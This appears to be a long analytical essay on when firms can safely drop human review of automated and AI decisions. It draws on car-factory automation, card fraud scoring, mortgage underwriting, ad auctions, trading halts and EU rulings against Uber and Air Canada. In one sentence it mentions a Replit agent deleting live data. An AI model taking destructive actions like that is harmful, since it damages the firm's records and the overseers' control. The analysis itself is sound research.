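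Some reversals reflect a shortage of human review. TechSpot reports that about 38% of managers in Robert Half's survey said they had underestimated the need for human quality control. Those firms appear to have removed the people who did the work and, at the same time, the people who could have checked the AI's work. Others missed workers' knowledge of the business, or found that the AI raised productivity less than expected. More reviewers would not necessarily have solved those problems.

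News reports miss some failed cuts and some successful ones, and nobody knows which they miss more often. The union made Commonwealth Bank's mistake public, but a firm without a strong union might have settled the matter quietly. Associated Press reporter Bussewitz (2026) notes in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back* that it is hard to know how common reversals are, and quotes Lucy Beaumont, an executive at the employment-testing company SHL, who says companies don't always announce them. Successful cuts can also go unreported, since a firm may not want to advertise that it needs fewer people.

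Even a reliable rehiring rate would not show whether staff cuts saved money on average. Suppose a firm cuts 50 jobs costing $60,000 a year each and spends $1 million a year on AI for two years. If the cut lasts, the firm saves $4 million over that period. If it restores all the jobs after one year and spends $500,000 on recruitment and training, it still saves $500,000, before counting lost business and severance pay. With a one-third chance of reversal, the average saving is about $2.8 million. The firm would lose money on average only if lost business and severance pay exceeded about $8.5 million for each failed cut. This calculation favors the firm because it assumes that a lasting cut drives away no customers.

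A firm can reduce the risk by waiting to make cuts. Kathy Ross, a Gartner analyst, told Gibson that firms should reduce staff only after AI has proven itself over a sustained period. Commonwealth Bank could have kept its 45 workers for a few months, compared the bot's effect on calls with the hours those workers spent answering them, and then left vacancies unfilled if the work had disappeared. It would have paid some unnecessary wages, but it would have had evidence before announcing that 45 people were redundant.

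## Over-automation in car manufacturing

Carmakers had to decide how many people to keep alongside machines long before banks and customer service teams did. General Motors and Tesla both installed robots that held up production. Toyota put people back on some lines so that workers would keep learning, and Ford added veteran engineers after its automated quality tools fell short. These cases are mostly about replacing workers, but they also suggest that a company can lose the knowledge it needs to improve a job when it removes the people who do it. The earlier formula leaves out this loss.

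### Tesla's Model 3

Tesla began building the Model 3, its first mass-market electric car, in mid-2017. It told shareholders that production would be "vastly more automated" than that of almost any other car (Tesla, 2017). It planned to make 5,000 cars a week by the end of the year and 10,000 a week at some point in 2018 (Tesla, *TSLA Update Letter 2017 2Q*, 2017), but its chief executive, Elon Musk, repeatedly had to postpone these targets.

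| Period | Tesla's target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2017 | Just over 1,500 cars | 260 |
| End of 2017 | 5,000 a week | 1,542 delivered in the whole quarter |
| End of March 2018 | 2,500 a week | 2,270 in the best week by mid-April |
| End of June 2018 | 5,000 a week | 5,031 in the last week |
| Third quarter of 2018 | 50,000–55,000 cars | About 53,000, or 4,100 a week |

Tesla's worst early bottleneck was the line that packs battery cells into modules. Suppliers had built key parts of it, and Tesla had to redesign two of the line's four zones. Some of the delay therefore came from a badly built line, not from the decision to automate.

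Tesla used other machines for jobs that suited people better. One robot used a vision system to lay fibreglass mats on top of the battery pack. Fortune (2018) reports that Musk called it "flufferbot" and told investors that machines are bad at picking up pieces of fluff. Tesla also moved parts on what Musk described to CBS as a "crazy, complex network of conveyor belts" (NZ Herald). BloombergQuint's *Inside Tesla’s Model 3 Factory* reports that Tesla tore out this system and used workers instead. In April 2018 Musk wrote that excessive automation had been his mistake and that "humans are underrated" (Korosec, 2018, *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits ‘Humans Are Underrated’*).

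Final assembly of the Model 3, where the painted body gets its seats, wheels and other parts, relied on hundreds of robotic lifters that often broke down. It had slightly fewer than 50 steps, and small amounts of downtime add up across that many. If 50 steps in a row each work 99% of the time, fail independently and have no spare stock between them, the whole line runs only about 61% of the time.

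In June 2018 Tesla built another assembly line in a giant tent within about three weeks, partly from scrap in its warehouses. Tesla (2018) says the new line's layout resembled that of the less automated line for its older models. The tent produced about 20% of the 5,031 cars made in the last week of June, according to Tesla (2018), so the original line must have made about 4,000. The tent's output took Tesla past its target, but most of the increase since April came from improvements to the original line.

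Musk called the tent line "way better" than the main one (Electrek, 2018), but Tesla told shareholders that quality and cost were roughly equal. Final assembly, excluding components, accounted for only about 3% of the cost of a Model 3, so even a line that cost nothing to run would have saved Tesla no more than that. Tesla took a large risk for this small possible saving, because a breakdown in final assembly could hold up every car.

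Tesla continued to rely heavily on automation. In its first-quarter letter, Tesla (2018) admitted to "adding too much automation too quickly" but described the return to manual work as temporary and limited to a few areas. Stamping, welding, painting and most battery and motor production stayed highly automated. After the changes, machines did 95% of the work on the body line. They also fitted seats, wheels and instrument panels, which are awkward for people to install. In August, Musk said output had risen because Tesla had switched some steps from automatic to manual and others the opposite way (Greentech Media's *After Q2 Production Ramp-Up, Tesla Edges Toward Long-Term Profitability*).

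Output normally rises after a new car's launch as engineers fix faults, so nobody can tell how much of Tesla's improvement came from removing machines. But Tesla could see that particular machines were stopping the line, which makes its admission that it had automated too much more convincing than if it were based only on output rising after the machines were removed.

### General Motors in the 1980s

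General Motors spent over $45 billion on acquisitions and automation between 1980 and 1985, more than Toyota and Honda were then worth together, according to *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors* (Helper and Henderson, 2014). That total includes the companies GM bought, so it overstates the spending on robots.

At GM's Hamtramck plant in Detroit, robots meant to paint cars painted each other, and the line stopped for hours while technicians fixed software. IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile* reports that removing unproven technology improved production. From 1986 to 1991, productivity rose by 65% and faults per car fell by 73%, which the plant's manager credited mainly to employee involvement. However, the plant had plenty of room to improve because it started out performing so badly.

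One GM factory did well without similar spending. In 1984, GM reopened its closed plant in Fremont, California, as NUMMI, a joint venture run by Toyota. The old plant had been one of GM's least productive, and 99% of NUMMI's assembly workers had worked there. NUMMI still reached productivity and quality comparable to Toyota's plants in Japan.

At GM's other plants, workers repeated one narrow task and a separate department inspected the finished cars. At NUMMI, Toyota made workers responsible for spotting faults and improving the process, and let them stop the line. A GM vice president ordered one manager to photograph every inch of NUMMI and copy it. The manager realised this wouldn't work because he couldn't photograph the workers' motivation or their relationship with management.

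*Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High Performance Manufacturing* (MacDuffie and Krafcik, 1992) compared 62 assembly plants around the world. It classed plants as "lean" if they kept few spare parts and trained workers to solve problems in teams, and as "mass production" if they kept large stocks and gave workers narrow jobs.

| Type of plant | Hours per car | Defects per 100 cars |
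|---|---|---|
| Mass production, little automation | 41 | 104 |
| Mass production, much automation | 30 | 79 |
| Lean, little automation | 35 | 73 |
| Lean, much automation | 22 | 49 |

Among highly automated plants, those using mass production needed 36% more hours per car and had 61% more defects than the others. MacDuffie and Krafcik conclude that automation works best with skilled workers who keep improving the machines, a practice Japanese plants called "giving wisdom to the machine".

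The averages support a slightly different conclusion, that automation and skilled workers both seem to help, but automation helps almost as much without the skilled workers. Automation goes with 11 fewer hours per car in mass-production plants and 13 fewer in lean ones, and with about 25 fewer defects in both. Very few lean plants had little automation, so this comparison is rough. The study also counts hours of work but not the cost of the robots, so a plant could look productive even if it spent far too much on machines.

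### Toyota's craftsmen

Toyota deliberately keeps some work manual. At its Honsha plant, workers under Mitsuru Kawai, a veteran of about 50 years, hammered crankshafts into shape by hand, a job that machines normally do. Kawai wanted to set aside part of every Toyota factory for manual work. He told reporters that automation comes from people developing skills by hand, standardising them, and then building them into machines (Jobs & Hire's *In among the robots, veteran Toyota staffer says manual labor is key* (2015)).

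By 2014 the crankshaft line was 96% shorter than three years earlier, and Toyota had cut the material wasted in making crankshafts by about 10%, according to NZ Herald. These figures come from Toyota, and Kawai had championed the method. Toyota reported no comparison with an automated line that engineers had tried equally hard to improve, and a shorter line isn't necessarily cheaper. The manual areas were also small. Robots still took part in 96% of the production process at Toyota's Motomachi plant.

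At Toyota's Kamigo engine plant, manual work later led to full automation. The plant first tried using robots to join pistons to their connecting rods in 2008. It went back to manual assembly because Toyota was opening engine plants abroad that lacked skilled maintenance staff. Workers then developed tools that made the manual job two or three times as efficient. In January 2025 robots took over the job, and the number of operators fell from three to zero, according to Toyota Times' *How Automation, Digitalization & Diversity Drive the Kamigo Plant's Evolution* (2025). The robots copy details of how people did the job, such as slightly tilting a part when picking it up.

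Toyota Times is the company's own publication, so it is unlikely to cover failures in detail. The example still shows that Toyota treated manual work as a stage in designing a machine and was willing to remove the operators once it had learned enough from them.

### Ford's veteran engineers

In June 2026 Ford disclosed that it had added 350 experienced engineers over three years. Its chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, said the company had relied more and more on automated quality systems without getting the results it wanted (Solis, *Ford Values Human Expertise Over Machines*). Charles Poon, who runs vehicle hardware engineering, said Ford had mistakenly thought that giving AI its design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality product.

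Only some of the 350 were former Ford employees, although many headlines said that Ford had rehired them all. Others came from suppliers, and *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short* quotes Ford's statement to Rosenholtz that it found the 350 "through internal promotions or new talent". The case is therefore weaker evidence of a reversed staff cut than the headlines suggest.

The veterans train younger staff, reprogram AI tools and hold mandatory weekly design reviews to look for possible failures before a design reaches the factory (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*). Ford also kept its AI inspection system, which uses more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants to check details such as hose and electrical connections. When the system finds a fault, it alerts an operator, who can correct it before the part moves on.

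Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in the 2026 Initial Quality Study by the research company J.D. Power. Ford had last ranked first 16 years earlier, according to The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026). A Ford spokesperson told Bussewitz that AI had been an important part of the gains, along with the engineers' expertise. Ford had also put engineering, manufacturing, supply and quality under one leader in 2023. Because these changes overlapped, the ranking can't show how much the veteran engineers contributed.

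The study covers only the first 90 days of ownership, so it misses faults that appear later. Recall figures look less encouraging. According to Rosenholtz, Ford was on course for fewer recalls in 2026 than in its record year of 2025, but they might affect more vehicles. Many recalls concern older designs that the veterans never reviewed, so their work may take years to affect these figures.

If each of the 350 veterans costs Ford $200,000 a year, together they cost $70 million. By mid-2024 recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year, so the veterans would pay for themselves by preventing about 1.5% of that cost.

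### Faults that nobody specified

Ford's design requirements state what a part must do. They are unlikely to list every way an earlier part met its requirements and still failed, but an engineer who worked on that part may remember how it failed. People can also notice such a fault without being told to look for it.

Software can help detect some faults it wasn't programmed to look for. At Toyota's Kamigo plant, software tracks how much power each machine uses. When one machine's power use jumped, workers inspected it and found a loose nut before it could spoil many parts. Toyota's experts say that staff need to know the equipment to explain why a graph has changed and decide what to do.

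Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads. Brooks Holtom, a management professor at Georgetown University, told Bussewitz that companies spend too little time working out where people add value before handing work to AI. If the experienced workers leave, the company may have no record of what they knew. Their replacements will also find it hard to learn the job if a machine now does it. Kawai's manual lines address this problem.

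The earlier formula leaves this out because it treats the error rate, *e*, as fixed. In the plain example, reviewing all 10,000 decisions loses the firm $2,760 a month. Suppose that during one month a reviewer traces 20 of the 200 errors to a single fault, and the firm fixes it and then stops reviewing. The firm now has 20 fewer errors a month at $200 each, which saves $4,000 a month and recovers the loss from the month of review in less than a month.

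An audit after the decisions took effect could have revealed the same fault. Because people learn from examining a system's work, firms have a reason to keep some of them doing it, but that doesn't necessarily justify making every decision wait for approval.

### Assembly lines and office decisions

Most of these cases are poor guides to whether a person should review an AI system's decisions. Tesla's Flufferbot failed because picking up fluff is physically difficult, and everyone could see when it failed. A bad loan can look fine for a year, so a lender that automates too much may take much longer than Tesla to notice its mistake. But the lender could restore human review without rebuilding a production line, provided it still employed people who knew how to judge a loan.

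Quality inspection is the closest comparison, but at Ford the AI checks work on the assembly line and a person corrects the faults it flags, which reverses the usual roles. Ford's experience therefore helps show whether automated checks can replace human reviewers. These checks seem useful for well-defined faults, such as a loose hose, but Ford found them insufficient on their own. The AI judge for the Remote Labor Index had a similar weakness when it accepted work that human graders rejected.

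Firms that automate decisions can learn more from the veterans' design reviews. One of Ford's 2025 recalls covered nearly 700,000 crossovers and led to an estimated charge of $570 million, or about $800 per vehicle. Inspectors who compare each car with the blueprint will miss a fault in the design itself. Reviewing the design once is cheaper and more likely to catch the fault. Knight Capital likewise needed a second person to check its software installation rather than its millions of orders. A lender could ask experienced underwriters to examine each new version of its credit model, and let the model decide on individual loans.

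A firm could also copy Toyota by giving staff a small random share of cases to decide from scratch, which would maintain their skills and help show where the system makes mistakes. At the car lender that Jansen and colleagues studied, loans decided by human underwriters earned 2.7 percentage points less than those decided by the machine. Letting people decide 2% of the lending would therefore have reduced average profit by only about 0.05 percentage points, not counting the underwriters' pay.

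## Industries where decisions without review became normal

In some industries, people stopped checking individual decisions decades ago. Software approves card payments and loans, picks the adverts on web pages, and buys and sells shares. Full automation lasted in these industries, so they can't show how often it succeeds, but they are more useful for working out why it lasted.

### Card payments

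When a shopper taps a card, the shop's terminal sends a request through a network such as Visa to the bank that issued the card. According to Visa's chief risk officer (Fabara, 2026, *Security at network scale*), the company's software checks the purchase against more than 400 risk factors within milliseconds. It then sends the bank a score from 1 (least risky) to 99, and the bank approves or declines the payment (PaymentsJournal, *Using Artificial Intelligence, Visa Is Combatting Fraud*).

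US networks processed 100.7 billion debit and prepaid card purchases in 2023, with an average value of $46, according to the Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs*. At the larger banks, about one purchase in 930 was fraudulent, and the average fraud cost $78. Fraud cost an average of 8.6 cents per purchase.

A reviewer who earned $20 an hour and spent 30 seconds on each purchase would cost about 17 cents per purchase. Even if reviewers caught every fraud, the checking would cost about twice as much as the fraud it prevented. Checking every purchase would also take about 420,000 full-time reviewers, and shoppers would have to wait at the till.

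At that price, reviewing a purchase would break even if its fraud risk were 0.21%, twice the average, so wages alone don't rule out checking the riskier ones. But a bank employee has little information beyond the data the software has already used. The cardholder knows whether the purchase is genuine, so banks send alerts and let customers freeze their cards.

Cardholders can also dispute a payment afterwards. In a chargeback, the bank takes the money back from the merchant, who can contest the claim. This makes many wrong approvals reversible, although someone still bears the loss. In 2023 merchants bore 50% of debit fraud losses, banks 28% and cardholders 22%.

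That split gives banks a reason to decline too many good purchases. A bank's share of a $78 fraud is about $22, while declining a good purchase costs it a fee of about 23 cents. On those figures alone, a bank would gain by declining up to 96 good purchases to stop one fraud, and merchants would lose those sales. The bank's real limit is lower, because customers whose cards keep failing will switch to another bank's card.

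There is little good public evidence on how often these false declines happen. *Minute by minute*, a Visa-sponsored Axios article, credits one scoring tool with cutting them by 85%, but a percentage cut doesn't show how many remain.

Most of the evidence that automated scoring pays also comes from Visa. In 2019 Visa estimated that its scoring helped banks prevent $25 billion of fraud a year across 127 billion transactions, or about 20 cents per transaction. US debit card issuers spent 2.8 cents per transaction on fraud prevention in 2023, so scoring would probably be worthwhile even if Visa's estimate were several times too high. But the estimate doesn't compare software with human reviewers.

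Debit fraud losses nevertheless rose from 0.078% of the value of purchases in 2011 to 0.176% in 2023, as more shopping moved online. But Fabara reports that the e-commerce fraud rate across Visa's network fell by 8% in 2025. Full automation has continued despite the rise because losses are still small relative to sales, and because people keep adjusting the system by setting thresholds, investigating disputes and retraining the models on confirmed frauds.

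### Credit scoring and mortgage underwriting

A credit score condenses a person's borrowing history into a number that predicts default. For a credit card or car loan, software can compare the score with a cut-off and decide at once. *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2009) found that automated scoring raised a large car lender's profit by roughly $1,000 per loan. Turning away risky borrowers and offering safer ones more generous loans contributed about equally to the gain.

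In mortgage lending, an employee of the lender collects documents and enters the borrower's details into an underwriting program. One of the first such programs was Loan Prospector, from Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders. If the program rated a loan "accept", Freddie Mac would buy it without further analysis. Otherwise, a person had to examine it. This is exception-based review, although people still supply the inputs for every loan.

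Early attempts to copy underwriters' reasoning in software failed, according to Foote, Loewenstein and Willen's *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015*. Models fitted to records of past defaults worked much better. Defaults are rare, so an individual underwriter sees too few of them to learn which combinations of risks matter.

Freddie Mac compared a one-page scorecard with underwriters on about 1,000 mortgages it had bought from one lender. The scorecard rated 700 of them in a few hours, while the underwriters took six months to review them all. Each method approved about half. Over the first three years, loans that failed the scorecard were nine times as likely to fall 30 days behind as those that passed. The loans the underwriters rejected did about as well as the ones they approved.

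Gates, Perry and Zorn repeated the comparison with two versions of Loan Prospector, and *Automated Underwriting* (Gates, Waldron and Zorn, 2003) reprints the results. In the table, a delinquency rate of 1 is the average for the whole sample, and delinquent means 90 days behind on payments.

| Loan Prospector | Underwriters | Share of loans (1995 version) | Delinquency | Share of loans (2000 version) | Delinquency |
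|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 24.0% | 0.21 | 44.7% | 0.66 |
| Accept | Caution | 20.8% | 0.21 | 42.7% | 0.75 |
| Caution | Accept | 27.5% | 1.75 | 6.9% | 3.52 |
| Caution | Caution | 27.7% | 1.52 | 5.8% | 2.55 |

The first two rows come close to a test of human review. If Freddie Mac had required an underwriter to approve every loan that the 1995 version accepted, the underwriters would have blocked 46% of those loans without changing the delinquency rate. Their review would not have helped with the loans the program flagged either, since the loans they approved performed slightly worse than those they didn't approve.

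The 2000 version accepted 87% of the loans and the underwriters accepted 52%, but the loans it accepted still had about a third fewer delinquencies than theirs.

Freddie Mac had already bought all these loans, so it could observe how the rejected ones turned out, which avoids the selective-labels problem. However, the original lender's underwriters had approved every loan, so the most obvious bad risks were probably missing. Underwriters might do better with a full pool of applicants. Freddie Mac was also testing its own product, and the 2000 version may have been trained on loans made in the same years.

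By 2003 Loan Prospector was handling 40,000 applications a day, as many as in all of 1995. Gates and colleagues cite an estimate by Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac's larger rival, that automation had cut the cost of making a loan by as much as $1,500. More recently, Fuster found in *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending* that technology-based lenders processed applications about 20% faster than others, without more defaults.

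### Removing a mandatory review

In a rare reversal, the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures mortgages for riskier borrowers, required human review of some loans and then dropped the requirement. From 2013, a person had to underwrite every loan to a borrower whose credit score was below 620 and whose debt payments exceeded 43% of income. In August 2016, the FHA began letting its scoring program approve these loans without human review, though people still reviewed those the program couldn't approve.

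Gao, Yi and Zhang (2024), in *Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets*, estimated the effect of the change by comparing low-score borrowers with higher-score borrowers, whom the rule had never covered. Lending to low-score borrowers rose by about 10%. Delinquencies within two years did not rise significantly, even where unemployment had worsened most.

Some of the gain probably came from easing lenders' fear of blame. The FHA can hold a lender liable for underwriting mistakes on a loan that defaults, but an approval from the FHA's own program offers some protection. Banks, which tend to be more cautious about regulators, increased this lending by 16%, compared with about 11% for other lenders. If reviewers are blamed for bad approvals but not for wrong refusals, they will refuse too many people (a high *w* in the earlier formula).

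The number of loans rose by 10% for white borrowers but only 1% for Black borrowers, and differences in demand explain at least half of such gaps. The study measures lending and delinquency, not lenders' profit. In 2019 the FHA sent some of these loans back to human underwriters.

### Accurate scores and the mortgage crisis

A loan officer in 1998 might have met two applicants with the same credit score and learned that one was about to lose his job. The officer would have refused that applicant, so the lender's repayment records would have included only the safer borrowers with that score, who usually repaid. If the lender later stopped asking about jobs and approved both kinds of applicant, it would predict too few defaults from those records.

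Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, argue that decisions without review became normal in subprime mortgage lending, which served borrowers with poor credit. After 2000, lenders sold many more of these loans to investors, who could see a credit score but not a loan officer's impressions. Lenders therefore had little reason to collect information that investors couldn't check. Credit scores and the size of the loan relative to the house's value explained 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost half by 2006.

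Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and applied it to later ones. It predicted too few defaults, and the error grew as lenders sold more loans. The error was largest for borrowers with low credit scores and little documentation, for whom a loan officer's knowledge would have been most useful. A similar model tested on loans from 1999 and 2000 had an average error of about zero, so the method had worked before lenders changed their behaviour. About half of the later error remained after the researchers allowed for house prices.

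Bad inputs made things worse. Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (December 2006) warned that fraud and careless data entry would make a program's recommendations invalid. It also noted that lenders still typically underwrote the riskier subprime loans by hand. Human review didn't prevent the crisis, probably because the reviewers worked for lenders that planned to sell the loans. Foote and colleagues blamed the boom mostly on a widespread belief that house prices would keep rising, an assumption that could shape both human decisions and models.

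US bank regulators responded in 2011 by advising banks to have people independent of a model's developers test it and compare its predictions with actual outcomes. These checks can catch a model that has stopped working, but with mortgages they may catch it late because defaults take months or years to appear.

### Online advertising auctions

While a web page loads, an exchange offers the advertising space to programs that bid on behalf of advertisers. If an advertiser values a click at $2 and its program estimates that one viewer in 1,000 will click, the program can bid up to 0.2 cents. The exchange usually has about a tenth of a second to collect the bids and choose a winner. Paying a person $20 an hour to spend one second on the bid would cost nearly three times as much as the advert.

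Nobody could run internet advertising auctions by hand, so there is no human result to compare them with. People set the rules, and an employee who improves one can affect millions of auctions at once. *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions* (Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2011) describes a field experiment at Yahoo in which revenue rose after the company used auction theory to choose new minimum prices.

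An advertiser notices overspending within hours but may never notice that its adverts don't work. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports that when eBay stopped paying for search adverts on its own name, almost all of the visitors those adverts had brought came through the free search results instead. In a second experiment, eBay turned off other search adverts in some regions and found that they had cost more than they earned. Its automated bidding may have worked exactly as intended, and checking individual bids would not have revealed the waste.

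Large losses come from faults repeated across many auctions. In 2018 a Google trainee accidentally bought blank yellow adverts across a huge number of sites for about 45 minutes. The Financial Times estimated the cost at around $10 million. A daily budget would have capped the loss, but budgets don't limit damage to a brand. In 2017 several large advertisers left YouTube after their adverts appeared beside extremist videos. Advertisers now use lists of excluded sites and topics to reduce that risk.

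### Electronic trading

A trading program decides what to buy, at what price and in what quantity, and an exchange's computers match its order with a seller's. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) examined races among firms to trade on the same information on the London Stock Exchange. The winner typically won by 5 to 10 millionths of a second.

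The best early evidence on costs comes from the New York Stock Exchange, which automated its price quotes in 2003, a few stocks at a time. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) used this gradual rollout to separate the effect of algorithms from other changes. For large stocks, algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, which is a cost to investors. Firms that supplied those prices earned more at first, but competition seems to have removed the extra profit. Trading firms also race each other to trade first, and Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending these races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%.

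The danger of automated trading became obvious on 6 May 2010, when a fund used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of share-index futures. The program set its pace by trading volume, with no limit on price or time. As other programs also sold, volume rose and the first program sold faster. US regulators later found that more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. Futures prices stopped falling after trading paused automatically for five seconds, and exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades.

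Several layers of limits now apply in the United States:

- Under the SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, a broker's systems must block orders that exceed preset credit limits or look erroneous, before they reach an exchange.
- If a large company's share price moves more than about 5% from its recent average and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes.
- If the S&P 500 index falls 7% or 13% in a day, all trading normally stops for 15 minutes. After a 20% fall it stops for the day.

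Market-wide trading halts, known as circuit breakers, took effect four times in March 2020. They give people time to review the state of the market, which is more manageable than reviewing individual orders. But rules alone aren't enough, since the market access rule was already in force when Knight Capital suffered its losses in 2012.

### Conditions that recur

| | Card payments | Mortgages | Online adverts | Share trading |
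|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Milliseconds | Minutes | About 0.1 seconds | Often well under a millisecond |
| Volume | 100.7 billion US debit and prepaid purchases (2023) | 40,000 applications a day at Freddie Mac (2003) | Billions a day | Over 10 billion US shares a day |
| Typical loss from an error | $78 | Often tens of thousands of dollars | Under a cent | Cents per share |
| Large loss | The card's limit or balance | Most of a loan, or many loans at once | About $10 million | Over $460 million |
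| Error appears after | Days or weeks | Months or years | Hours, or never | Seconds |
| Who bears it | Merchants, banks, cardholders | Lender, investor or insurer | Mostly the advertiser | Mostly the trading firm |
| What people still do | Set thresholds, settle disputes, retrain models | Verify documents, decide referred cases and appeals, audit models | Set budgets, exclusions and auction rules | Set limits, handle halts, test software |

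In three of the four industries, a single error usually costs so little that checking every decision would be a waste. In the fourth, mortgages, an error is expensive and slow to appear, but lenders had records of many past defaults, and the program could send uncertain cases to a person.

In each of the four industries, firms make the same narrow decision repeatedly, so they can measure the error rate and expect it to stay similar for a while. Each industry also has some way to limit a fault that affects many decisions at once. That protection was weakest in mortgages, where investors relied on models and nothing automatically stopped lending when the models began to fail. Lenders that sold their loans also bore less of the loss, so they had less reason to notice the failure.

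General-purpose AI agents only partly meet these conditions. Their tasks vary, and success at one is a poor predictor of success at the next. The best system on the Remote Labor Index still failed more than half of its projects in November 2026. Customers can also learn to manipulate an agent, as fraudsters do with card systems, but a small firm has no team like a card network's to spot new tricks and retrain the model.

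A firm's protection against an agent's mistakes depends largely on what the agent acts through. An agent that buys supplies with a company card is subject to the card's limit and chargeback rules, and one that trades through a broker is subject to the broker's order checks. An agent that edits a customer database or sends emails has no such protection unless the firm builds it, as Replit found when its agent deleted live data.

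A firm can come closer to these conditions by giving an agent a narrower job. Suppose an agent decides 1,000 refund requests a day, each for $30 or less, and software stops it once the day's refunds exceed the usual total by $2,000. Human review at $1.50 per request would cost $1,500 a day. If a fault made the agent grant every request, the firm would lose about $2,000, only a third more than the cost of one day's review, provided someone investigated before restarting the agent. The cap wouldn't help customers who were wrongly refused refunds, so the firm would also need to give them an easy way to reach a person.

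## Legal liability for decisions no person reviewed

A customer who can't get a person to correct an automated mistake may take the firm to court. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, so the airline refused to pay, and Moffatt went to British Columbia's small-claims tribunal.

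In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The chatbot's incorrect answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

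An award that small can't justify checking every chat, since it would pay for about 540 checks at C$1.50 each. But a chatbot may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks. If 1,000 customers won the same damages, Air Canada would owe about C$650,000. Comparing the chatbot's answers on refunds with the airline's policy before launch would prevent this much more cheaply than reading each conversation.

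The airline lost because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, not because it lacked a human reviewer. An employee who gave the same advice by phone could also have made the airline liable. Moffatt phoned an employee that day to ask about the size of the discount, and there is no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the case doesn't show how much testing would have been enough.

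### When a score counts as the decision

European law restricts some decisions because no person took part in them, even if the decisions are correct. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Automatically refusing an online credit application is a standard example. The article does not cover reordering stock, because that isn't a decision about a person.

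A firm can still fully automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When a firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Handling these requests can cost much less than having a person check every decision. Suppose a firm makes 10,000 decisions a month, 2% of people ask for reconsideration, and each case costs $10. The firm would pay $2,000 a month, compared with $15,000 to check every decision at $1.50 each.

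A lender might hope to avoid Article 22 by buying scores from another company and making the final decision itself. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her her score but withheld the factors behind it as a trade secret, and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

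The court ruled that the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, Article 22 wouldn't apply to the agency, and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply therefore falls on the agency as well as the lender. The ruling did not ban credit scoring, which a contract, a law or consent can still permit.

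Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that having bank staff involved didn't help, because they followed the score almost every time. That could be a problem for a firm with an accurate system, because even careful reviewers will nearly always agree with it. However, the EU court relied on the German court's description of the banks and did not examine how their staff worked. A firm could defend its review with other evidence, such as how many planted errors its reviewers catch.

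### What counts as meaningful review

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more closely at the role of human reviewers in three linked rulings on the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one case, Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber said that software flagged possible fraud and two members of its risk team made the final decision. Uber's internal rules required them to consider facts beyond the software's output.

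The court did not accept this for three of the drivers. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted those drivers or let them respond. The judges found that the reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act" and overturned the lower court on this point, according to the barristers' chambers Fountain Court (2023). Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account, so the court found it plausible that a person had really been involved and rejected that driver's Article 22 claim.

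The court therefore accepted one conversation as sufficient human review, but not the use of two reviewers per case. The ruling depended on what Uber could prove, so it doesn't require firms to hold such a conversation. BDK Advokati, a law firm, concludes that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If a firm's reviewers only rubber-stamp decisions, a court may still treat those decisions as fully automated.

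Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber, Ola found to violate drivers' rights* reports that, besides account closures, the court counted assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and scoring them for fraud risk as automated decisions. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to comply and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

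### The €825 million fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over events between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the regulator found that Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. It also found that Uber had told drivers too little about these decisions. France's regulator, the CNIL, which passed on the original complaint, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026).

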